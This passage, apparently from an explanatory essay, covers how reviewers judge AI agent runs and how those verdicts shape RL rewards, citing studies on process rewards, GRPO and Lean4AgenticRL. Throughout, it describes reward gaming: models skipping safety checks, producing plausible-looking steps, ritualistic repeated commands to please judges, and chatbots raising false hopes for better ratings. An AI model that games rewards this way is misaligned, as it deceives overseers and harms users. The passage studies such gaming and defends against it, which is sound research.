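Critics also object that withholding a result discards evidence. Forensic examiners have long argued that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes William Thompson's model of the path from forensic decision to conviction. The model shows that when irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Similarly, a reviewer who demands less proof of carelessness after a bad result will catch a few more careless agents but also condemn more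 careful ones.

The objection is stronger when the trace has large gaps. The reviewer should then answer "can't tell" in the first part and use the result as a reason to look for the missing records. If those records no longer exist, the result can still count as weak evidence.

Following rules is also different from good judgment. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi added a rule that required the agent on a simulated support desk to take its steps in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 planted faults in which the agent repeated a lookup instead of reading the policy, and it raised no false alarms on the correct scripted runs. But when a model handled the requests, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main checker had passed. Some of the 27 may contain faults the main checker can't detect, but a rule that rejects more than half of such runs is probably too rigid to serve as a verdict.

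That is why the form asks separately about which steps were skipped, why they were skipped and what was at risk. Suppose the storage service was unreachable, and a full disk was about to crash the server and destroy 20 hours of work. Deleting the folder unchecked, with an expected loss of four hours, could then be the better choice. An agent can also complete every item on a checklist and still misread what it finds.

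Finally, reviews take time and money. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge needed 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation, so a sample of 59 would take about ten minutes. Taking a majority vote of three judgments tripled the time without a measurable gain. His runs had only about six steps, and real traces can be far longer. Nakayashiki paid $245 to write nearly 34,000 lessons, or about 0.7 cents each. People's time is likely to cost more, especially for preparing files and settling disputes. A team could reserve the full procedure for incidents and a small random sample, and use automatic checks for the remaining runs.

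### When verdicts become training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A mistaken verdict used as a score therefore changes the model itself. An outcome reward scores how a run ended, and a process reward scores the steps in it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that outcome rewards can reinforce runs that contain errors but happen to reach the right answer.

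A common training method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. Suppose the tasks involve old backup folders, and nine in ten of the folders have a newer copy. Attempts on those folders succeed whether or not the model checks for the copy, so checking raises the score only on the folders without one. If the designers leave out those folders and also reward speed, the model will learn to skip the check.

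Process rewards can correct this by giving credit for the check in every task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they have worked well in mathematics, but warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed something similar when they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit film trailers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn, and a separate system that included a different model scored the finished work. Training combined the two:

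*A* = *A*<sub>outcome</sub> + *λA*<sub>process</sub>

Each *A* on the right measures how far a score lies above or below the average for attempts at the same task, and *λ* sets the weight of the process score. With *λ* fixed at 0.5, the process reward at first improved the model's use of tools and encouraged it to inspect the images. Later the process scores kept rising, but the model completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. It reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. On three of the four kinds of task, it ended up scoring lower than a model trained on outcomes alone.

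Zhao and colleagues then reduced *λ* to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates. The average score on new tasks rose to 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone and 0.284 before training. The gain was largest on the longest tasks, which involved sound and transitions.

This remedy may suit video editing better than work in which a careless agent can get a good result by luck. Once *λ* reaches zero, only the outcome counts. An agent that had learned to look for a newer copy could then unlearn the habit, because in nine tasks out of ten the check would again bring no reward.

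Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, tried to prevent "ritualistic behaviors" in coding agents, such as running the same test several times to satisfy a judge that expects repeated attempts at a fix. They divide each run into stages and check whether each stage met its goal. A separate program looks for empty gestures, such as repeated commands. It can only deduct points, so an agent can't earn anything by pleasing it. Before any such deduction, a step receives one of four rewards:

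| Result of the run | Stage met its goal | Stage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The small weight on the stages limits how much an agent can gain by looking careful. It also builds outcome bias into the reward, because a poor stage in a successful run gets a higher reward than a good stage in a failed one. That may be acceptable in coding, where tests decide whether a run succeeded and luck usually plays a small part, but it would be a poor way to teach an agent when to delete backups.

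Another remedy changes how the step scores are combined. Suppose a judge gives one agent 0.9 for each of ten pointless file listings, then 0.1 for an unchecked deletion. Adding the scores gives that agent 9.1, while an agent that takes three sound steps at 0.9 each gets only 2.7. If the lowest step score is used instead, the first agent gets 0.1 and the second 0.9. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a similar change, from the sum of future rewards to their minimum, substantially reduced the gaming of process rewards. This remedy still depends on the judge recognising the bad step.

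The strongest argument for showing results to whoever gives the rewards comes from *RLHS* (2025), which concerns chatbots that advise people on decisions. If users rate the advice on the spot, a chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* proposes simulating what happens after the user acts on the advice and collecting the rating only then.

Using results this way is compatible with judging conduct. If the chatbot had information that contradicted its advice, the later disappointment reveals a fact it could have known, which is one of the form's grounds for revising a verdict. Simulation also lets a reviewer average over many endings instead of relying on one. For the backup folder, the average would count about four hours against every unchecked deletion, whether or not a newer copy existed in that case.

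Zhao and colleagues scored the finished work separately, which let them see that the process reward was failing. A team that rewards careful conduct needs a similar independent check, such as a set of test tasks in which the newer copy is missing. An agent that has learned only to look careful may search the storage service, find no newer copy and delete the folder anyway. The team should keep these tasks out of training so that the agent can't learn to pass them without becoming more careful elsewhere.
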